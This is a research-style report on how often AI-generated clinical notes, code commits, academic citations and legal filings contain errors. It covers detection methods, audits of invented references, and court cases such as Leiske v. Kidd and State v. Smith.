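Several studies compare the quality of AI and human notes, with conflicting results. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* describes a US Veterans Health Administration test in which 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from the same five recorded visits. The human notes scored higher for all five visits, and the widest gap was 43.8 to 20.3 out of 50. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and human notes from the same appointments. The AI notes scored slightly higher overall (37.1 against 34.6 out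 of 40) but slightly lower on accuracy. The scores in both studies rate the quality of the notes and don't show how many errors they contained.

*One note in three* reports that a scribe vendor found invented information in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The 20% figure means either that physicians invented information surprisingly often or that the reviewers were strict.

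The closest thing to the missing study is a simulation in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, took an hour's break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians rated all the notes without knowing how they had been written.

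| | Written by hand | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (out of 5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Completeness (out of 5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Conciseness (out of 5) | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

The edited notes scored better than the handwritten ones on all three measures, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Editing made the drafts more concise, but raters judged them slightly less correct and complete. However, the raters saw each draft six times and may have come to recognise it. When the researchers used only the first rating of each case, the differences in correctness were no longer significant. The physicians already knew the cases when they edited the drafts, which probably made them faster and may have helped them spot errors.

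Song and colleagues then looked for errors in the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. For the omissions, the researchers checked the handwritten notes instead of the edited ones and found that in 21 of 36 cases the physician had left out the same item when working without AI. Those omissions would be classed as AI errors because they first appeared in the drafts, but the AI probably made no difference to them. The researchers did not search the handwritten notes for errors that the drafts had avoided, so even this experiment doesn't measure the AI's net effect on errors.

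## AI-written code followed after it is merged

Software developers keep a fuller record of their work than clinics do. They store a program in a *repository*, which preserves every version, and save each change as a *commit* with a date, an author and a short message. To add commits to a shared project, a contributor usually opens a *pull request*, which someone reviews and then merges or rejects. If researchers can identify a change that an AI system wrote, they can use this record to check months later what happened to it.

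### Recognising AI-written changes

Researchers mostly identify AI-written code by the traces the tools leave. Some coding agents commit under their own account. Others commit under the developer's name and add a line such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" to the commit message. Some leave only a configuration file, which shows that someone set up the project for the tool but not who wrote any particular line.

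A search for only one kind of trace can miss nearly all commits involving an AI coding agent. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace. They found 850,157 commits involving Anthropic's Claude Code, but only 3.3% of them were under the agent's own account. They found only 843 commits by OpenAI's Codex, although a separate collection lists 814,522 Codex pull requests. Projects often squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name.

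Developers can also switch the co-author line off, so an unsigned commit isn't necessarily human work. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, trained software to recognise agents' commits without the signatures. Long messages helped identify agents, with a median of 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. But about 6% of the commits were by agents, and at that share the best detector was correct for only a third of the commits it flagged. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been unsigned AI work.

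Signatures can also make human work look AI-written. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) discarded 29 of 498 security advisories because the apparent coding agent, "Devin", was a human contributor with that name.

### Finding the change that introduced a fault

The standard method, SZZ, traces a bug backward from its repair. Researchers look for a commit with a word like "fix" or "bug" in its message, see which lines it changed, and find the earlier commit that last changed those lines. If a developer fixes a wrong date in a clinic's booking program by correcting line 40, SZZ attributes the bug to the previous commit that changed that line, even if that commit only renamed a variable. If the fault was a missing check, the repair may only add lines, which leaves no old line to trace.

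*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) calls automatic tracing unreliable for security flaws. Language-model agents trace bugs better than the original method, but the improved agent in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) scored only 0.65 and 0.75 out of 1 on two collections of known bugs.

### Issues in 302,600 AI-authored commits

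Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for problems without waiting for someone to repair them. They ran *static analysis*, software that checks code for known bad patterns without running it, on the versions just before and just after each AI-authored commit. They matched warnings of the same type at about the same place in both versions, since an old warning can move when someone inserts a line above it. They counted an unmatched warning in the later version as introduced by the commit if it was on a line the commit had changed.

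The dataset covers 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 fairly popular public repositories. It includes only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code. *Code smells* are patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it.

| Type of issue | Issues introduced | Share of issues | Commits affected | Common example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | Catching every error without distinction |
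| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | Using a variable that nobody defined |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | Building a file path unsafely |

About 91% of the AI-authored commits introduced no detectable issue, while the rest introduced an average of 17.5 each. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

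The ranking of the assistants depends on the measure. GitHub Copilot had the lowest share of commits with an issue (7.5%) and Gemini the highest (14.8%). Devin had the fewest issues per commit (0.89) and Claude the most (1.95). Developers may give the tools different jobs, and commit size also affects these figures. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median Copilot commit 26, so Claude's commits had more code that could contain issues.

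Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version of their repository. This rate is not comparable with the survival rates for edited drafts, because it leaves out everything developers fixed before they committed the code. Not all the issues that disappeared were repaired, since an issue also counts as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the file. The search also covered side branches, so some of the code may never have been in the main version of a program.

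Issues more than nine months old were about as likely to remain (22.8%) as those under three months old (21.3%). If developers were steadily fixing old issues, a smaller share of the older ones should remain. Perhaps most issues that disappear do so early, although the older and newer issues may also come from different kinds of project.

Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and judged 85 to be real. They also found that the software had misjudged whether 15 of the 99 were still present. Their accuracy figures imply that it had marked 45 of the 99 as surviving, twice the 22.7% share in the full dataset. A few commits with very many issues may largely determine that overall share, in which case it is a poor guide to what happens after a typical flawed commit.

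### What a remaining warning means

The issues counted as "real" include some that may do no harm and others that make a program fail. In one project, Copilot wrote a command that ran through the system shell, which is dangerous if an outsider can influence the command's text. The text was hard-coded, so the line was a risk only if someone changed it later. In camera software from Intel, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The program failed with an error, and a developer added the definition three weeks later.

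The survival figure does not separate the different reasons a warning stays in the code. Developers may have seen it and not cared, as with an unused variable, or they may have missed it because the faulty line rarely runs. In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit, which can make the program hang, but only if the other server fails to respond. The request was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

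Static analysis also misses many serious faults. For example, a booking program that consistently shows patients the wrong date may contain no suspicious pattern. The 22.7% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many AI errors harm users, and the true share could be higher.

### What human-written code would show

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-authored commits with human ones, because unsigned commits may contain AI code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 pairs of functions, which are short, self-contained pieces of a program. In each pair, people wrote one version for a real project, and an older AI model wrote the other from a description of what the function does. The same analysis software checked both.

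The AI versions were about half as long as the human ones and more often had simple, repetitive faults, such as inputs the function never uses. The human code had problems typical of programs modified for years. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security warnings, and more severe ones, but in C the human versions had more high-severity warnings about memory. Much of the code in the debt study was Python, so human code might well have produced fewer security warnings there.

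But the models saw only a description, not the surrounding program, and nobody edited their output, so the comparison covers raw drafts rather than merged code. Code from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, still had defects on about two thirds of 600 tasks and triggered security warnings on about a third, though Improta and colleagues had chosen tasks that tend to cause such issues.

Evidence from real projects is more favourable to AI. Khosravani and Mockus looked at which commit came just before a human bug fix in the same file. For three agents, it was an AI commit 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as the agent's share of all commits would predict. However, they counted only fixes by humans, so the count misses mistakes that developers asked the agent to repair. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used SZZ and also found no sign that agents' contributions carry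 a higher risk of defects. Unlike the experiments with assisted programmers, these projects did not assign AI at random, so agents may get easier work.

Other researchers measure how long a line of code lasts before someone changes it, and their results conflict. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways to find out why. Code from assistants that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. Devin works more independently. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did once the analysis allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. A change to a line is also weak evidence of an error, because developers change working code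 to add features.

### Security flaws in merged and rejected pull requests

Any flaws in merged code got past whatever review the project required. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 security-related pull requests from 33,596 AI-generated ones and ran static analysis on the code before and after each. They found 853 new warnings in 104 of the requests. The table adds up their results for five assistants.

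| Outcome | Pull requests | With at least one new warning |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Of the requests they decided on, projects merged 64% of those with a warning and 61% of those without. The warnings apparently had little influence on the decision, perhaps because reviewers missed the flaws, considered them harmless or recognised false alarms. Rabbi and colleagues found that rejections often had other causes, such as inactivity or missing tests.

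Counting warnings instead of pull requests changes the results considerably, because 15 rejected Copilot pull requests contain at least 421 of the 853 warnings. The same 15 contain 289 of the 306 warnings about inefficient text-matching patterns, which may let an attacker overload a program. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that AI systems often write such patterns without checking them, but their evidence comes largely from these few pull requests.

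### Reverts

In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

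He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which are changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. They did not track which changes the reverts undid, so their result does not show whether developers undid AI-written changes more often than others. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, another agent, developers reverted 1.38% of the agent's commits and 1.03% of human ones.

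A revert also requires someone to notice the error and undo the whole change instead of patching it:

*Reverts due to errors = errors × share noticed × share of those undone*

Suppose 50 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious error, and developers notice 20 of these and revert 5. If the number with errors doubles to 100 but developers, now reviewing less, still notice only 20 and revert 5, the revert rate stays the same while the number of unnoticed errors rises from 30 to 80. These figures are invented, but the fall in human review makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that unnoticed errors are rising even if the revert rate is steady.

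He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change. Within two weeks of the merge, developers were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature. The researchers could not tell whether a fix concerned the same code, and they acknowledge that both measures miss defects. They conclude only that there is no evidence of a sudden drop in quality.

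### Published vulnerabilities

Some errors become public when someone reports a security flaw and it receives an entry in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 such entries linked to AI-written code between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity. To attribute a flaw, the project traces the repair back to the commit that introduced it, as in SZZ, and checks that commit for an AI tool's signature. A language model then assesses whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

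The researchers scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24%, or about 11,200, had a known fix to trace. The 78 cases come from that subset, and the rule misses any AI code there without a signature. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, called an earlier count of 74 a lower bound. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and seems to rely heavily on AI-written code. Most traces of AI use in the project are gone, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Based on projects like this, Zhao made an informed guess that the true total is five to ten times the count.

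The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Developers were also producing more AI-written code, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the code was becoming less secure. Reports of all kinds were increasing too. Segal and colleagues found that GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, published at most 422 reviewed advisories a month in 2025 and at least 1,366 a month from March to July 2026.

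Segal and colleagues also found 448 advisories that cite a commit with an AI signature. The cited commit is usually the one that fixed the flaw, so 448 is not a count of flaws that AI caused.

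## Errors found in published papers, court filings and official reports

Journal articles and court briefs rarely show which sentences AI wrote, so researchers mostly look for AI errors in them by searching for references to works that don't exist. Anyone can check whether a cited work exists. Such references were rare before language models, and older papers show how many to expect from other causes.

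*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 paper on computing education that cites "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", supposedly on pages 36 to 42 of a 2020 conference volume. No article in that volume starts on page 36, and the cited title doesn't appear anywhere else. Checking one of the paper's claims about how students learn would take much longer than checking this citation, and experts might disagree about the answer.

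*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared papers from four supercomputing conferences in 2021 and 2025, ignoring misspellings and other small errors. None of the 2021 papers cited a title that did not exist at the location given, but 13 of the 353 papers from 2025 did, with 38 such citations in total.

Establishing that a cited work doesn't exist is difficult because software may garble its title or databases may not include it. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) therefore treats a partial match as probable garbling and only a near-total mismatch as probable invention. Denny and colleagues manually checked 828 references whose listed authors seemed wrong. In 229, the reference was correct in the published paper but wrong in the database's copy, and another 188 were acceptable variants.

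Automatic checkers have the same difficulty. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The tool that caught the most faulty references (32) also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. These rates are rough because the test used only three documents, but an editor who rejected papers because such a tool flagged them would reject many honest ones.

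### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoid this problem by not judging individual references at all. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three of the archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) hold preprints, which authors post before peer review, and PubMed Central holds published biomedical articles. The search for each reference had up to three stages:

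1. Software extracted the title and looked for it in two large databases, which found 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model discarded items that weren't academic works, such as news articles. After the researchers had also improved the extraction of titles, a second search left 1.54% unmatched.
3. For those, the researchers searched Google Scholar. They accepted a reference as real if they found the work, or if several papers cited the same title.

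Some of the references still unmatched were real works that the search had missed. Zhao and colleagues estimated how many from the years before language models came into wide use, when the unmatched rate was fairly stable, and subtracted them:

*Invented references = unmatched references − unmatched references expected at the earlier rate*

The unmatched rate began to rise in 2023 and rose most steeply from the middle of 2024. These are the estimates for August 2025:

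| Archive | Main fields | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. That total includes the effect of anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. It could be too low, since the third stage accepts an invented title once several papers have copied it.

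Language models are the most likely main cause of the invented references. arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers. Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, as one would expect if authors ask a model for sources, get a mixture of real and invented ones, and don't check them all.

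Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented 20% to 91% of the references they supplied. The rates in the archives are far lower, but they don't show how many invented references authors caught, because nobody knows how many references authors took from models.

### From preprint to journal

Zhao and colleagues also checked the published PubMed Central versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They report that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure reflects the combined effect of peer review, editing, the authors' own revisions and anything else that happened between posting and publication.

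The survival rate for invented references may be somewhat lower, because a reference to a real but obscure work can also go unmatched, and nobody had a reason to delete it. If half of the unmatched references were real and all of those stayed, then 35.3 of the 50 invented ones in every 100 unmatched references would have survived, or 71%.

The 85.3% figure also leaves out invented references that authors deleted before posting a preprint, and preprints that no journal accepted. If journals tend to reject papers with bad references, they stop more of those references than the figure implies.

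ArXiv's moderators screen submissions before they appear. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in the manuscripts they rejected were invented, several times the share in those they accepted. But moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references got past moderation.

A journal's high standing offers limited protection against these errors. In PubMed Central, the journals with the least scientific impact had the highest error rates and those with the most had the lowest, but among the journals in between, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

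### Two audits, two very different counts

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues published another large audit as a letter to *The Lancet*, covering about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and that publishers had not corrected or otherwise responded to 98.4% of those papers.

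Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Zhao and colleagues' total is larger partly because it includes the three preprint archives, but the two audits' results differ even for PubMed Central. Articles in Zhao and colleagues' sample from that archive have 51 references on average, so an invented share of 0.27% comes to about 1,390 invented references per 10,000 articles. That is 27 times the rate Topaz and colleagues found at the end of 2025, which was 51 per 10,000 according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

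Badalova and Mayr's comparison of the methods suggests why. Topaz and colleagues verified only the 97.1 million of 125.6 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, which are codes that lead to a work's official record. They counted a reference as fabricated if its code led to a different work and its title was in none of the major databases. This rule excludes invented references with no code, which could explain much of the gap if most invented references lack one.

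The two figures probably also differ because Topaz and colleagues identified particular references and checked them manually, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess that may include other matching failures. The lower count is safer as a minimum. The true level in biomedicine is uncertain by more than a factor of ten, although both audits date the sharp rise to mid-2024. The Decoder notes that biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so text from ChatGPT's first year would have appeared months later.

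Neither audit proves that a model invented any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues found two authors who appeared on 11 papers in the same surgical journal. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references, some on topics as remote from surgery as gut bacteria. This looks like the work of a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of fake or worthless papers, and paper mills were already fabricating material before they had language models.

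### What conference reviewers missed

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched all 17,842 papers from six language technology conferences for invented references. Software flagged 2,950 papers, and manual checks confirmed an invented reference in 295. Of those 295, 20 were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 were from 2025 (2.59%). The two most selective groups of papers at the most recent conference included 105 of the 295.

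About two thirds of the 295 papers had only one or two suspicious references, typically in a list of about 40. Sakai and colleagues argue that only a reviewer who knows the cited literature well would notice such references, and that reviewers often handle unfamiliar topics in limited time.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 invented references that the company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari argues that the reviewers missed these references because each combines several plausible features, such as a fitting title and the names of real researchers. About a third of the references included a working link or identifier that led to a different paper.

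One of the 100 fake references listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another had "Firstname Lastname". No expert who read those would find them plausible, so the reviewers probably never read that part of the list, which would also explain how the subtler fakes got through. If so, having someone check every reference would help more than making reviewers better at spotting fakes. The organisers of ACL 2026, one of the conferences in Sakai and colleagues' series, ran such a check on the final versions of accepted papers. Badalova and Mayr report that it found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 of them.

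Disclosure rules haven't helped much either. All four supercomputing conferences required authors to acknowledge their use of AI, and none of the papers acknowledged using it for citations. Bienz and colleagues found one reference, to a real work, whose web address ended in a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. The paper that cited it disclosed only help with grammar.

An author can also pick up an invented reference without using AI. One of the 100 invented references at NeurIPS had already appeared in the first version of another team's preprint, though later versions corrected it. Ansari suspects that a model learned the reference there and repeated it, but the NeurIPS authors could equally have copied it from the preprint. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. A careful author who looks up such a title will find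 an entry and may take it as confirmation that the work exists.

### Court decisions about invented material

Court filings get a check that papers lack, because the opposing side gains from finding mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material that AI invented. It also includes some decisions involving alleged but unconfirmed AI use.

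The database contained about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed the database. It grew by about five entries a day in both periods, though some of these may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

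Of the 2,184 entries, 1,492 are American. Of these, 885 concern people who represented themselves and 587 involve a lawyer. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in only 116 of the 587, and the others include warnings and orders to explain. Courts often don't know which tool someone used, and the database lists the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries.

AI can invent evidence as well as citations. Scarcella's *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (2026) describes a brief in which a New Mexico lawyer, appealing a client's murder conviction, relied on police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. Catching the error required comparing the brief with the trial record, because a search for fake case names would have missed it.

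### Leiske v. Kidd

The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over who had to advance legal fees, shows how an error can persist after it has been corrected. Richard Rollo, who represented the plaintiffs, chaired the AI subcommittee of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger and was leading the firm's test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), Rollo used the tool to help draft and shorten arguments in a brief, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without personally checking the citations.

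The judge's letter to the lawyers, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), sets out what happened next:

- On 22 January 2026, Rollo filed the brief.
- On 27 January, the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law.
- On 28 January, Rollo admitted the use of AI, attributed the failure to the paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief. It removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements.
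- On 29 January, after the defendants objected again, Rollo insisted that the cited cases were real and supported the arguments.

For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who manage a company almost always have a financial interest aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea.

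The correction made the remaining error harder to find. When the sentence was in quotation marks, anyone could search the decision for the quoted words and see that they weren't there. Now a reader has to read the decision and judge whether it supports the sentence. In the terms used for the doctor's letter, someone had read the passage and noticed the problem but failed to fix it.

The plaintiffs still won the fee dispute in February. Brinsa reports that on 13 November the court ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. It excused the firm, which had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. Rollo had completed several of these courses and led training at the firm, so ignorance of the risk can't explain the mistake. Three people shared responsibility for the check, and the one who knew which passages came from AI did not do it.

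### State v. Smith

In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief appealing a criminal conviction, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The lawyer acknowledged that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but could not explain how they got into the brief. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the section containing them. The court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where the citations came from.

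The cases are propagated errors if a model invented them, but human-introduced errors if the lawyer garbled real ones. Her statement could be true even if the cases came from AI, for instance if she copied them from a document that someone else had produced with it. The brief alone doesn't show where they came from. Within days, a public tracker of AI incidents had listed the incident with generative AI as the system responsible, although its rules exclude decisions that don't establish the origin of the errors.

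Courts can't always rely on a lawyer's account of an error. Brinsa describes a US federal prosecutor who filed a document with invented quotations and later told the court it was a draft filed by mistake. Justice Department investigators found that the errors came from an AI platform and that the prosecutor had knowingly misled the court.

Software that claims to recognise AI writing is unreliable on legal documents, whose standard phrases give it little to work with. Stanford researchers examined 127,518 civil complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. Brinsa reports that in one sample from Santa Clara County, changing a single detector setting raised the share of complaints classed as AI-written from about 10% to about 98%. The researchers used documented cases of AI fabrication to choose better settings, and they trust the results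 for a whole court more than for any single filing.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Government reports usually have no peer reviewers or opposing party to check them. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department about the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte's review nor the department caught these errors before publication. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney who wasn't involved in the report, noticed them.

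Deloitte then issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI tool, and repaid part of its fee (98,000 Australian dollars, according to Ansari). The recommendations did not change, which may be justified, since they could rest on the consultants' own examination of the system. But as in *Leiske v. Kidd*, replacing a bad reference doesn't show whether the sentence it supported is true. Someone has to check where the claim came from, because if the model supplied both the claim and the reference, deleting the reference leaves the model's claim in the report.

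### From known cases to a rate

Charlotin's entries are only those inventions that someone caught and a court wrote about:

*Recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an invention × share caught × share that lead to a decision*

Suppose lawyers file 500,000 AI-assisted documents in a year and the database gains 400 cases. That could happen if 1% of the documents contain a fabrication and 8% of those end up in a decision, which would leave 4,600 unrecorded. It could also happen if 0.1% contain one and 80% of those end up in a decision, which would leave 100 unrecorded.

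The Stanford study gives a partial estimate of the first term. In Santa Clara County, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. The database's American entries involving lawyers rose much faster, from 14 in 2024 to 361 by October 2026. Lawyers may have become more careless, but judges and opponents have also learned to look for AI errors, and complaints in one county are a poor guide to briefs nationwide. The database can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

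The audits of papers come closer to measuring an error rate because they covered every paper in a collection, rather than only those that drew complaints. But their percentages are of all papers, including those whose authors didn't use AI to find sources. If 2.6% of papers at a conference contain an invented reference and authors used AI to find sources for a quarter of the papers, about 10% of the AI-assisted papers are affected. If authors used AI for nearly all the papers, the figure is close to 2.6%.

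### Real references, false claims

Invented references may also become a less reliable sign of other errors as models improve. Bienz and colleagues tried and failed to get GPT-5, now superseded, to invent an entire reference, although its references still had wrong authors and extra words in the titles. They expect entirely invented references to disappear. The rate of invented references in biomedical papers was still rising in early 2026, but many of those papers would have been written with older models. If the rate falls, people may conclude that authors have begun to check their work when only this type of error has become rarer.

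Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists mistakes in AI-written briefs that a search for fake cases won't find. The briefs concede points the client didn't need to give up, drop strong arguments from earlier filings, rely on decisions that a higher court has set aside, and cite real cases for claims those cases don't support. Zhao and colleagues believe that misused real references are more common in science than invented ones, but nobody has a reliable way to count them at scale.

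Such an audit would also need a new baseline. Denny and colleagues cite research from before language models which found that authors in computing education sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of papers they cited. Unlike the rate of citations to invented works, the earlier rate of misrepresentation was therefore not close to zero. To measure what AI has added, experts would have to sample papers from before and after 2022 and check each claim about a cited work against the work itself, which could take hours per paper.
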